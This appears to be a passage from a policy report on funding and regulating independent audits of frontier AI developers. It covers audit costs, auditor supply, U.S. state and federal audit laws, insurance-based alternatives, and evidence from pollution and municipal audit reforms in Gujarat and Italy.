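
One audit therefore costs $5.5 million, while two cost $3 million each. A third would require a second team, because the first has no time left. The average cost per audit would then rise to about $3.8 million until the second team took on another audit.

The cost of an extra audit therefore depends heavily on whether a team is available. If one is, the auditor gains from any fee above $0.5 million. If every team is busy, the auditor has to hire and equip six more people, which costs $5.5 million in the first year. A buyer who pays only the $0.5 million relies on someone else having paid for the team. To get more audits, somebody has to cover the fixed costs of new teams, and probably has to promise the money before those teams have finished any work.

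Salaries are the largest fixed cost and one of the least certain. If auditors had to double them to compete with the developers for staff, each of the two audits would cost $4.2 million instead of $3 million.

Computing could cost about $3.6 million per audit, the higher estimate in Section 2, which would raise the average cost of an audit to $6.3 million. Developers usually provide tokens free, and those tokens probably cost them much less than the list price. A fund that paid the list price would be giving some of its money to the companies under audit.

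Auditors interpret a model's score by comparing it with human performance. A model that finishes a hacking task in an hour is more worrying if a skilled person needs a week. Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder, has called for tests that challenge world-class experts and take them days or more, and these are expensive to calibrate. Paying three experts $150 an hour to spend 16 hours each on each of 40 tasks would cost $288,000. This is mostly a fixed cost, because the auditor can compare later models with the same results until the tasks become too easy. But the auditor would have to repeat experiments that measure whether a particular model helps beginners do better for each new model. The cost of one large experiment of this kind could exceed the total added cost in the table.

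Secure facilities are a fixed cost for similar reasons. Hurel and colleagues list ways outside access can go wrong, including stolen passwords, accidental leaks and access that continues after the work ends. An auditor needs protection against all of these before its first client gives it access. It can save money by working in the developer's offices on the developer's devices, as Transluce will, but then it depends on the developer for its tools.

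The auditor's bill does not include the developer's staff time. For its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received two versions of the model, access to its unedited reasoning, a guide to setting up the tests and answers to a questionnaire. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post before publication. If a longer audit took half the time of five employees for four months, and each employee cost $600,000 a year, the developer would spend $500,000, the same as the auditor's added cost.

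A developer that hosted four auditors at once could face four such bills. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers appoint one person to coordinate the work, and that both sides use standard terms so they spend less time negotiating. A shared fund could reimburse the staff time, which would also weaken a developer's excuse for limiting access.

### Prices in related fields

Published estimates for AI auditing are no more precise. *Apollo Research*, on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki, quotes a blogger's guess that METR spent about $5 million a year and Apollo $15 million. The blogger thought OpenAI might need $25 million to replicate their work, because nonprofits can pay lower salaries. These are an outsider's guesses about whole organisations, and METR's recent fundraising suggests that its budget is now larger. They are more useful for comparing the cost of auditing with that of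 building a model. The same blogger expected GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so the auditing would have added at most 0.1 percent.

Prices for financial audits are better established. Enron paid $25 million for its audit in 2000, according to Brundage and colleagues. That would have covered about eight of the $3 million AI assessments, even without adjusting for inflation. The largest listed companies still commonly pay tens of millions of dollars a year, and these fees are a good guide to what a big company can afford for a yearly outside audit. At $3 million for each of the four kinds of risk, a frontier developer would pay $12 million a year, about half of what Enron paid.

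Financial audit fees are a poor guide to what AI auditors need to charge. Financial auditors work to detailed rules and can give much of the routine checking to junior staff, whereas AI auditors have to invent many of their tests. Financial audit fees also rise with the number of subsidiaries and transactions, but a frontier developer can create serious risks with a fairly small workforce. A high fee does not guarantee a good audit, as Enron showed.

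A closer comparison is the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. Auditors check how platforms manage risks to the public, such as the spread of illegal content, and had to develop methods for this new kind of work. But these audits are narrower than an audit of a frontier developer, because they mainly check whether one service complies with the Act, and large accounting firms could reassign existing staff to do them.

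The Act does not require audit reports to state the fee. Anyone planning a fund for AI audits would benefit from asking platforms and their auditors what the audits cost, and especially how the price changed between the first year and the second. A large fall would suggest that much of the first year's fee paid for developing methods, which early buyers of AI audits should also expect to pay for.

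### What money can speed up

Money can relieve a shortage of computing within a day, because a developer can raise an auditor's token allowance that quickly. Secure offices and equipment take longer, perhaps a few months. Coefficient Giving expects access for outside evaluators to become harder as security tightens, so a room that meets a developer's requirements this year may not meet them next year. It has invited research into ways for developers to prove claims about a model without giving auditors direct access to it, but says this would require significant breakthroughs.

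Experienced people are harder to add. Suppose each auditor, including those trained the year before, could train one newcomer a year, and nobody left. Today's 30 auditors would become 60 after one year and 120 after two, more than the 84 needed for 28 assessments. But if a third of them left each year, perhaps for better-paid jobs at the developers, there would be 40 after one year, about 53 after two and 71 after three, and the total would not pass 84 until the fourth year. Higher pay would help keep trained people in auditing, though it could not produce experienced auditors immediately.

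Brundage and colleagues see growing quickly without losing quality as one of the field's main challenges. They recommend an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for particular specialties, which would let a new firm do narrow work before it audits a whole company. They also suggest that auditors subcontract or form consortia. A small cybersecurity firm and a biology laboratory could then bid together instead of each hiring experts in the other's field. Both ideas should help new auditors enter the field if the entry requirements are modest. A demanding entry examination would reduce the number of qualified auditors just when buyers wanted more.

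The paper also proposes a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms and able to withdraw accreditation. This body would need experts too, and if it hired ten inspectors from today's 30 auditors, a third of the current workforce would stop doing audits. It would take fewer people away from audits if it began with a few inspectors and added more as the field grew.

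Auditors' access depends on developers as well as on money. OpenAI told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that it expected to share what it learned from embedded assessments to help set good practice for the industry. Until developers agree on common terms, each new auditor will probably have to negotiate its own, and a fund could pay a team for months before the team saw any useful evidence. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few team members examine the most sensitive material on the developer's premises under strict confidentiality. That might speed up some negotiations, but the rest of the team would have to rely on colleagues who cannot tell them everything.

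Accepted methods may take the longest to develop. A model's score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives it instructions and tools. OpenAI reports that the harness can noticeably change the results of its cybersecurity tests, and that a standard harness may make a model look less capable than it is. METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol also depended heavily on how METR analysed the results. Two competent auditors could therefore test the same model and disagree. Paying for both audits would still be worthwhile if the auditors published enough detail for others to see why they disagreed.

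Brundage and colleagues want donors, governments and developers to fund research and trials that would make the two highest assurance levels possible. They also recommend automating audit procedures where feasible. Automation could save much of the time auditors spend on logs and repeated tests. Human experts would still have to decide what to look for, because AI agents' judgement compared poorly with a researcher's in the Hugging Face investigation.

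### Whether governments should do the most sensitive work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) studied nine mostly American auditing systems in high-risk industries and found that public bodies tend to do more of the work where the information is sensitive, companies' claims are expensive to check, the risks are uncertain and an accident could badly hurt outsiders. In aviation, public bodies help design the checks, collect the evidence and judge it. In radio device security, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and public bodies assess the auditors.

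Stein and colleagues conclude that public bodies should take a direct part in the most safety-critical tests of AI models, especially those that examine a model's internal workings. Private auditors, under public supervision, could handle company governance, security and tests that only involve asking a model questions and reading its answers. In what they call a rough estimate, a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of public employees for this, as it does for nuclear safety and the life sciences.

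There are good reasons to have governments run the most sensitive tests. Charnock and colleagues warn that people with deep access to a model might reconstruct parts of it, and that auditors who work for several developers could carry trade secrets from one to another. A public body does not depend on developers' fees. It can also use classified knowledge, which a private auditor might not be allowed to see, to judge whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon.

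The evidence for a broader public role is weaker. The nine cases show who does the audits in each industry, but Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure effectiveness. Public bodies may be slower and less flexible than private ones. Governments can also change their priorities, as the American institute's new mandate showed. METR's work inside Anthropic suggests that a private auditor can do a good deal of sensitive work if the developer withholds a few secrets, such as the design of its models.

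Hundreds of new public jobs would also be several times the number of auditors who now do long assessments, which is 30 or so. If a government hired those existing auditors, private organisations would lose roughly as much capacity as the government gained. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public institutes run training programmes and share their tools as well as doing audits themselves. The British institute already gives away Inspect, its software for running model tests. Using it can reduce the fixed cost of starting an audit team, because the team has less software to build.

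## Laws that require or license audits, and the proposal that insurers pay

Illinois is the only American state that requires frontier developers to hire outside auditors, starting in 2028. California and Connecticut have passed laws under which the state approves auditors, but developers don't have to use them. A bill before Congress would make audits compulsory nationwide. These laws could create a lot of new work for auditors, but they let developers choose and pay their own auditors. Under a rival proposal, developers would have to buy insurance, and the insurers would commission the audits.

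### What each law requires

Several of the laws refer to independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses or designates to assess AI systems.

| Law | Who must have an audit | How often | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (signed July 2026) | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly from 2028 | The developer | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
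| California SB 813 (signed September 2026) | Nobody | No set interval | Whoever wants an audit | The audited company may pay market rates |
| California AB 1405 (signed September 2026) | Nobody, but auditors must register from 2029 | No set interval | Whoever wants an audit | Auditors pay a registration fee |
| Connecticut's pilot (passed spring 2026) | Nobody | No set interval | The company, from up to five approved IVOs | Usually the company |
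| Federal FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (proposed) | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years | Yearly | The developer | The developer may pay |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment (proposed) | Frontier developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years | Every six months | The developer, from licensed IVOs | Usually the developer |

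SB 315 had support from both parties. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, but only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires each large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. Every year an auditor must check whether the developer follows the framework, and assess its internal controls and how much authority its senior safety staff have. Mowshowitz complained that none of OpenAI's voluntary assessments checked whether the company follows its own policies, so the Illinois audits should fill a gap. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them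 on the premises and take no notes. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

The main weakness is the standard the auditor uses to judge the company. The Act lists ten subjects that a framework must cover but sets no minimum level of safety. Developers can also release new models between audits. Before each release they must disclose how much outside evaluators were involved, but they could truthfully answer that none were. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version and use that the auditor examined. Under that rule, a yearly audit could be out of date within weeks.

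The FRONTIER Act would go further. Representatives from both parties introduced it on 23 July 2026, and it was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). A new official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and license the IVOs. The largest developers would need a yearly compliance audit and assessments by an IVO, which would judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is much harder to judge than whether a company follows its own rules, and two competent IVOs could easily disagree. Kalkar and colleagues give a six-month interval for the assessments, but Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), published by one of the sponsors, describes them only as ongoing.

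California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating IVOs. Nobody has to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. This gives developers some reason to buy audits, though probably not a strong one. Accounts of the bill disagree because lawmakers changed it so much. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes a version with a state commission on AI standards, and another account reports that the bill would have shielded developers from lawsuits and that it failed. The signed law, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains neither the commission nor the shield.

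The companion law, AB 1405, regulates auditors. From 2029, anyone who sells or conducts the audits it covers must first register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the signed version only bars them from seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. This is much weaker than the cooling-off period that Brundage and colleagues recommend, since an auditor could write a favourable report and apply for a job at the company as soon as the audit ends.

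Registration fees may also discourage small auditors. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of running an earlier version of the scheme at $5 million to $10 million a year. If fees covered the full cost, each auditor would pay $100,000 to $200,000 with 50 registered, or $5,000 to $10,000 with 1,000. The law is not limited to frontier AI, so the lower figures are more likely, but the state would be wise to charge small nonprofits less than large accounting firms.

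Connecticut's consumer protection department may approve up to five IVOs under a multi-year pilot. An IVO's certificate would help a company defend itself in court but would not fully protect it. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea, and an Ohio bill would create a voluntary licence. MLex (2026) quotes Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, predicting that 2027 will be "the year of the AI audit". She may be right about legislation, but compulsory audits will start after 2027.

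### How many audits the laws would require

If all seven developers that Brundage and colleagues compared meet the Illinois thresholds, Illinois will require seven audits a year. The other state laws require none.

Under the FRONTIER Act, every large developer would need one compliance audit a year, and every very large developer would need two IVO assessments on top of that. With *L* large developers, of which *V* are very large, the total would be:

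*L* + 2*V*

If five of the seven developers were very large, the total would be 17 a year. It could be higher, because the federal revenue threshold is low enough to cover companies that spend billions on AI but earn little. The Illinois law counts only revenue, so it does not cover them. Three more such companies would bring the total to 20.

Adding the state and federal totals together would give too high a figure, because the bill would stop states from imposing their own audit requirements for catastrophic risk from frontier AI. Representative Trahan's office names the Illinois law as one of the bill's targets. Even without that clause, Illinois could accept an equivalent federal audit in place of its own.

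Five teams of six auditors can now do about ten long assessments a year, by the estimate in Section 3. If the audits required by law took as long, those under the Illinois law would take four teams and those under the FRONTIER Act nine. But developers already use the existing teams for voluntary work. If the number of auditors grew from 30 to 40 by the end of 2027, as in Section 3's example where a third of them leave each year, they could do about 13 assessments in 2028. Ten voluntary assessments and seven Illinois audits would total 17, four more than they could do. If a compliance audit took half as long as Apollo's visit to OpenAI, the shortage would almost disappear.

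When auditors are short of time, the voluntary assessments will probably be cut first, since developers aren't fined for cancelling them. The public might then gain seven compliance checks and lose four deeper investigations into how models behave. The number of audits would rise, but whether that is an improvement depends on how good the compliance checks are.

Large accounting firms could relieve some of the shortage. Illinois requires an auditor to have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier safety, so an accounting firm could do the routine checks itself and hire a few specialists for the rest. That would use the specialists' time better. But if ten firms all hired the same dozen specialists, there would be more auditors with hardly any more expertise among them.

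### What a fixed start date does to prices

A start date announced well in advance gives auditors time to train people. Illinois lawmakers moved the start date of their Act from 2027 to 2028, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. The governor signed the Act in July 2026, so the original date would have left auditors less than six months to prepare.

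Prices rise sharply when an audit requirement takes effect before there are enough auditors. Suppose seven developers need an audit in 2028, but auditors have time for only five, and each audit costs $3 million to carry out. Avoiding a fine and bad publicity is worth $10 million to one developer, $9 million to another, and so on down to $4 million for the seventh. The five that value an audit most must pay more than $5 million each, because otherwise the sixth would outbid them. Together they pay at least $10 million more than the work costs, and auditors still complete only five audits.

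The extra money may do some good later if auditors use it to train people, but they will do so only if they expect the work to last. Congress could interrupt it. If the FRONTIER Act became law in December 2027, the Illinois requirement might lapse just before the first audits began, and the first federal audits would not be due until December 2028. A firm that had hired a team for Illinois would then have to pay it for a year without the expected work. Even if the Illinois law survives, no particular auditor is guaranteed any of the seven contracts a year. A legal requirement is therefore a weaker assurance of work than an advance market commitment.

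Higher fees would also have little effect on METR and Transluce, which refuse them. If they did Illinois audits for free, their donors would be paying for some of the world's richest companies to comply with the law. Otherwise, the companies would have to use other auditors.

The number of audit teams needed also depends on how the deadlines fall within the year. Seven audits in the same four months would occupy seven teams, but four teams could do them all if developers spread them over a year. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor annually from January 2028 but does not fix a month, so they could spread the work out. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require every developer that already qualified to hire its compliance auditor by the same date, one year after enactment. Congress could reduce the rush by staggering the deadlines.

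### Exemptions for scarcity and for price

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes allowance for a shortage of auditors. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect society as a whole. A developer may skip this if the model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already gone through the process. It may also skip it if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

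The exemption for scarcity is sensible, because a rule that nobody can obey either stops all releases or leads companies to ignore it. But a developer can create the scarcity itself by offering terms that no good auditor would accept. It could demand ten years' experience of frontier models, offer $50,000 for six weeks' work and forbid publication without permission. It could then report that its search had failed and claim the exemption.

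Regulators could prevent most of this by publishing minimum terms for a genuine offer, including the fee, time and access. They could also keep a list of available qualified auditors and refuse the exemption whenever someone on the list would have accepted those terms. The list would also show how serious the shortage was.

An exemption based on price would let a developer skip the audit if the cheapest offer exceeded a ceiling. A developer would find it harder to qualify by advertising the job badly, but could still push the price up by demanding unnecessary extras or asking only expensive firms for quotes. If the ceiling were $4 million, auditors who knew this and had little competition would have good reason to ask for $3.9 million, even if the work cost them $3 million.

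The ceiling could also keep the number of auditors from growing. In Section 3's budget, a busy team's audits cost $3 million each, but a new team that does only one audit in its first year has to recover $5.5 million. A $4 million ceiling would exempt a developer whose order would have paid for a new team. A price-based exemption therefore needs either a ceiling above the cost of starting a team or a subsidy for that cost.

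Illinois has neither exemption, but its fines could limit what developers are willing to pay for an audit. The penalty for skipping an audit is up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If an audit cost $3 million, a company that cared only about money would pay the first fine instead. Skipping the audit would also bring lawsuits from the state's attorney general and bad publicity, but it would still be safer to set the penalty well above the likely cost of an audit. The FRONTIER Act allows up to $1 million per violation per day, so the maximum fine would exceed the cost of a $3 million audit by the fourth day.

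### Whether developers should hire their own referees

Supporters of IVOs argue, with good reason, that governments understand frontier models less well than the companies that build them, and that a detailed rule may be obsolete soon after it takes effect. The state could instead decide how safe the models should be and license private auditors to check them. Competition between the auditors is supposed to improve their methods. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield calls this a regulatory market, and the policy writer Dean Ball has proposed a version that Fathom, a nonprofit, turned into model legislation.

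AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, also published by the Institute for Law and AI, objects that developers would usually choose and pay the IVOs, which would recreate the conflict of interest in financial auditing. Before the September signing, the essay reported that SB 813 had failed, but its objection applies equally to the version that passed.

The laws reduce this problem but do not remove it. Like the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, they forbid fees that depend on the result but let a developer change auditors the next year. Illinois also forbids the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, but does not define "financial interest". A shareholding would clearly count, but it is less clear whether Accenture's business with Anthropic would. California's limit to "reasonable market rates" could prevent a developer from rewarding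 a friendly auditor with an inflated fee, though there are few other fees to compare with when only a handful of firms sell audits.

The FRONTIER Act has stronger protection. IVOs would have to report their sources of funding and show that they are independent of the AI industry. The Department of Commerce would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. In Section 1's terms, this raises R, what an auditor loses when an over-lenient report is discovered, because an IVO without a licence loses every client. It could also lead IVOs to recommend dozens of minor corrections so that they could point to one of them after an accident. And since serious accidents may be rare, an IVO might keep its licence for years even if its audits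 were poor. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, would report annually on IVOs' independence, which should help as long as it reviews some of the audits as well as the conflict-of-interest forms.

### Letting insurers commission the audits

The essay in AI Frontiers proposes compulsory liability insurance instead. A developer would need cover for harm to third parties, and the insurer would want to know how likely that harm was before agreeing to pay for it. The insurer could lose a lot of its own money if its auditor missed a serious danger. It could also refuse cover to a developer that kept the auditor out, a power that most other payers lack.

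How much an insurer would spend on an audit depends on how much cover the law requires. Suppose the law requires $1 billion, and the insurer thinks a developer is equally likely to be careful or careless. A careful developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of an accident that uses up the whole cover, so the insurer's expected claims are $1 million a year. A careless developer has a 1 percent chance, which raises expected claims to $10 million. If an audit reveals carelessness and the insurer can insist on improvements, the insurer saves $9 million in expected claims. Since the chance that the developer is careless is one half, the audit is worth $4.5 million to the insurer, more than the $3 million it costs.

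With only $500 million of cover, the same audit would be worth $2.25 million, and the insurer would skip it or buy a cheaper one. The break-even point is about $670 million of cover. Insurers also often split large risks. If ten insurers each took a tenth of the $1 billion, the audit would be worth only $450,000 to each, and they would be tempted to free-ride, like the companies in Section 1. They would have to share the cost or let one of them manage the audit for all.

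An insurer has no reason to care about losses above the limit of its cover. If the limit is $1 billion, an accident that causes $100 billion of damage would cost the insurer the same as one that causes $1 billion. The insurer might therefore give little weight to measures that would make a terrible accident less severe, although it would still want to prevent one.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) proposes a two-step test. The first step is to ask whether companies already take too little care for reasons an insurer could correct. The second is to ask whether insurers would actually correct them, since insurance also makes policyholders less careful by shifting the cost of accidents to the insurer (moral hazard). Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

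Frontier AI does well on the first step because developers could cause more damage than they could pay for, they are racing for market share, and one company's accident would hurt the reputation of the others. Trout adds that founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. He thinks insurance is most useful for catastrophes that hurt people other than a company's customers, because customers cannot punish the company in advance by buying elsewhere.

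The second step is harder. Insurers have sometimes written safety codes, inspected companies and paid for safety research. But they have also underpriced risks to win business, and encouraged clients to fill in checklists or hide information that might help someone sue them. If several insurers competed for OpenAI's business, one could offer a low premium and ask few questions, just as an auditor might go easy on a client to keep its business. The insurer's managers might collect premiums for ten years before an accident proved them wrong.

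The shortage of loss data makes such mistakes more likely. Car insurers learn from millions of accidents, but frontier AI has no comparable record. Suppose seven developers had each operated for four years, or 28 years in total, without an accident costing $1 billion. By the usual statistical standard, each developer's yearly risk could still be anything from almost zero to about 10 percent, so the fair yearly premium for $1 billion of cover could be anything from almost nothing to about $100 million. An insurer would learn a lot from a good audit, so the lack of data gives it a stronger reason to buy one, but the same lack of data makes it easier for a careless insurer to defend almost any price.

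Many insurers do not want to sell this cover. Some have begun to exclude harm from AI, and Trout notes that insurance policies typically exclude the kind of catastrophe he has in mind. If a law made insurance compulsory and nobody offered it, developers would have to stop work unless lawmakers exempted them. That exemption would be open to the same abuse as the EU's exemption for scarcity.

Trout's solution is a narrow mandate that covers only catastrophic risks and leads to a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). With only one insurer, a developer could not switch to a more lenient one. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer that insured itself would gain nothing new from an honest audit.

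A mutual would give developers a direct interest in each other's safety. If seven equal members shared a $700 million loss, each would pay $100 million, so each would want strict audits of the other six. American nuclear power already works partly like this under the Price–Anderson Act, which makes the other reactor operators contribute if an accident exhausts a plant's private insurance. But the seven AI developers might agree on easy audits for everyone, especially if they cared more about the AI race than about their premiums. Independent directors and a requirement to publish audit reports could each make this harder.

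Publication matters because an insurer needs the findings only for itself and may prefer to keep them secret, since a damaging report could help people who sue its client. If victims have to prove exactly how a developer was careless, few may succeed, and the insurer will have little reason to pay for a deep audit. Trout therefore favours holding developers liable without proof of fault, making a single party liable for the harm, or both. The Illinois Act does neither, and it creates no new right for private citizens to sue.

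The two approaches could be combined. Illinois requires developers to hire an auditor and publish the report, and a separate law could require them to insure against catastrophes. The insurer could then refuse cover unless it had approved the auditor and the scope of the work. The developer would still sign the audit contract, but it could no longer switch to a more agreeable auditor without its insurer's permission.

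## An experiment in Gujarat that changed who paid the auditors

In 2009, researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat began a two-year experiment in which industrial plants stopped choosing and paying their own pollution auditors. The auditors became far less likely to pass plants that broke the legal limits, and the plants polluted less. But the researchers changed the auditors' assignment, pay and supervision together, so the result supports only the combination of changes.

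### The old system and the new one

In 1995, farmers sued Gujarat's government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal. The state's High Court then ordered outside audits of polluting plants, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) by 3ie, a nonprofit that supports evaluations of development programmes, including this study. Each plant hired its own auditor, who reported to the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Hardik Shah, who worked for the board and was one of the study's investigators, said the fees barely covered proper measurement. An auditor could therefore save money and keep the client by inventing a low reading. Even the plants and the auditors thought the system was failing.

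Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative at 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They picked 233 plants at random for the new system. The other 240 formed the control group and went on choosing and paying their auditors as before. At the 233 plants, the researchers made four changes:

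1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central pool. The fee was the same whatever the auditor found, and high enough to cover proper measurement.
3. They sent independent technical staff to a random sample of the plants soon after the auditor's visit to measure the same pollutants again.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

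The researchers raised the money for the pool themselves, so the experiment did not test whether plants would accept a levy or whether a regulator could collect one.

### What the auditors reported and what the plants did

In the control group, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot that come out of a chimney. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but far fewer of the repeat readings did. For example, a plant that emitted 300 milligrams might have received a reading of 140, which would pass and still look genuine.

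Across all pollutants, auditors in the control group falsely reported compliance in about 29 percent of readings. The new system reduced this by 80 percent, to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more truthfully at the plants where the researchers assigned and paid them. The improvement therefore did not come simply from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

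Plants under the new system also reduced their emissions, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary from plant to plant). *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from the authors' research network, J-PAL, puts the reduction at 28 percent, but the paper's own measure is safer to use. The heaviest polluters accounted for most of the reduction, probably because they had the most to fear from the regulator once it knew their true emissions.

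The experiment is much less informative about the supply of audits. The court had already decided which plants needed an audit, so the extra money bought better audits of the same plants. The new audits cost more than the old ones because the auditors had to take the measurements. The money was well spent, but the results don't show whether a larger budget would have attracted more auditors.

### Why the experiment cannot single out payment

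*Outsider Oversight*, a 2022 paper on AI audits, attributes the improvement in accuracy to payment from a common pool. The pool was part of the treatment, but the other changes could have produced the same result without it.

Section 1's comparison between dF, the expected loss of fees, and qR, the expected loss from being found out, shows why. Suppose an auditor expects $10,000 in future fees from a plant and a harsh report adds 50 percentage points to the chance of losing them, so dF is $5,000. If the chance of exposure is 1 percent and exposure would cost $50,000, qR is only $500, and the auditor gains by being lenient. Random assignment could make honesty the better choice by reducing d to zero, even if nobody checked the readings. Repeat measurements could do the same by raising q to 20 percent and qR to $10,000, even if the plant still hired the auditor. Someone who saw both changes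 made together could not tell which had worked.

Comparing the two years does not solve the problem, because auditors began the second year with both accuracy pay and a year's experience of repeat measurements. To separate the effects of random assignment, pooled payment and repeat measurements properly, the researchers would have needed eight groups of about 59 plants, one for each combination. Groups that small would have made modest differences hard to detect.

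Pooled payment is also the change least likely to work alone. If a fund paid but the plant still picked the auditor, an auditor who wrote a harsh report could lose the next job, as before. A fund for AI audits would have the same weakness unless it also chose the auditors.

### What Gujarat adopted

The regulator's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission and did not introduce it until 2015. Software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed price for the audit. J-PAL's press release announcing the reform, *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, said the regulator would also have auditors' work double-checked. 3ie found that by 2019 the regulator had not sent anyone to repeat the measurements. Officials read the audit reports instead, which is a poor substitute because an invented reading of 140 milligrams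 looks the same on paper as a real one.

Officials did not explain the omission. 3ie suggests that the regulator may have lacked money or staff, or that existing auditors may have used their influence against repeat measurements. Gujarat now has a system that the experiment never tested. If repeat measurements caused most of the improvement, much of it may have disappeared. A fund for AI audits should set aside money for checks from the start, since they are easy to postpone once the rest of the system is running.

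Regulators in two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, consulted on similar reforms but made no changes. Neither state had an audit system to reform, and their rules only required plants to certify their own compliance.

India's national government issued rules in August 2025 for registering environmental auditors and assigning them to projects at random. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025*, a commentary by two law students, identifies two weaknesses. If an auditor and a government official disagree, the official's report prevails, although the official must give written reasons and a senior colleague must approve them. The rules also do not require anyone to publish the audits. Together these weaknesses could undo much of what random assignment achieves, because an official who wanted to protect a company could overrule an honest auditor without the public seeing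 the original finding.

### Random assignment in Italy

A reform in Italy gives better evidence about how auditors are assigned. Italian towns must have their budgets audited, and mayors used to control the choice of auditor. A law passed in August 2011 replaced this with a random draw, which took effect in each town when its auditor's three-year term ended. Vannutelli (2022), in *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs*, compared towns where the draw had taken effect with towns still waiting for it, using data on about 5,600 towns from 2007 to 2015. National rules kept auditors' pay within narrow limits before and after the reform, so a change in pay cannot explain the results.

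When auditors were chosen by random draw, the share who lived in the town they audited fell from 31 percent to less than 1 percent, and the share reappointed for a second term fell from 57 percent to 1 percent. Towns with a randomly chosen auditor increased their debt repayments by 9 percent and their budget surpluses by 8 percent, mainly by collecting more property tax. The effect was larger where the previous auditor was in a first term and could still hope for reappointment. Vannutelli calls this evidence suggestive, but it is what one would expect if fear of losing the job had made auditors lenient.

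These results support random assignment, but Vannutelli measured the towns' finances, not the accuracy of the auditors' reports. Italian auditors also advise the towns throughout the year, so some of the improvement may have come from better advice. Vannutelli found larger gains where the auditors had more expertise, which suggests that a random draw should take qualifications into account.

After Italy's reform, almost 14,000 new auditors joined the list and made up about 60 percent of it. People without connections to a mayor now had a fair chance of work. But the new auditors were already qualified accountants, from a profession with more than 150,000 registered members, and frontier AI has no comparable pool of qualified people. About a fifth of the auditors drawn first turned the job down, most often when the town was far from home. Italian towns could go to the next name on the list,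 but a fund with only two suitable AI auditors might have nobody left if both refused.

The reform also met resistance, and in December 2019 large towns won back the right to appoint the heads of their audit committees. Large towns probably have more influence over national politicians than small ones do, and the largest AI developers might use their influence in the same way.

### Carbon offsets

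A more recent study, of carbon offsets, describes the problem but does not test a solution. Companies buy offsets to compensate for their emissions, and the projects that sell them usually choose and pay the auditors who confirm the benefits. Cary Coglianese and Cynthia Giles studied 95 projects that had significantly overstated their benefits, according to Transparency International U.S.'s *Auditing Carbon Offsets Integrity Failures in the VCM* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Auditors Fail in Role of Safeguarding Carbon Offsets* (2025) reported that Coglianese and Giles concluded that auditors paid this way cannot vouch for a project's credibility, partly because of unconscious bias towards the client.

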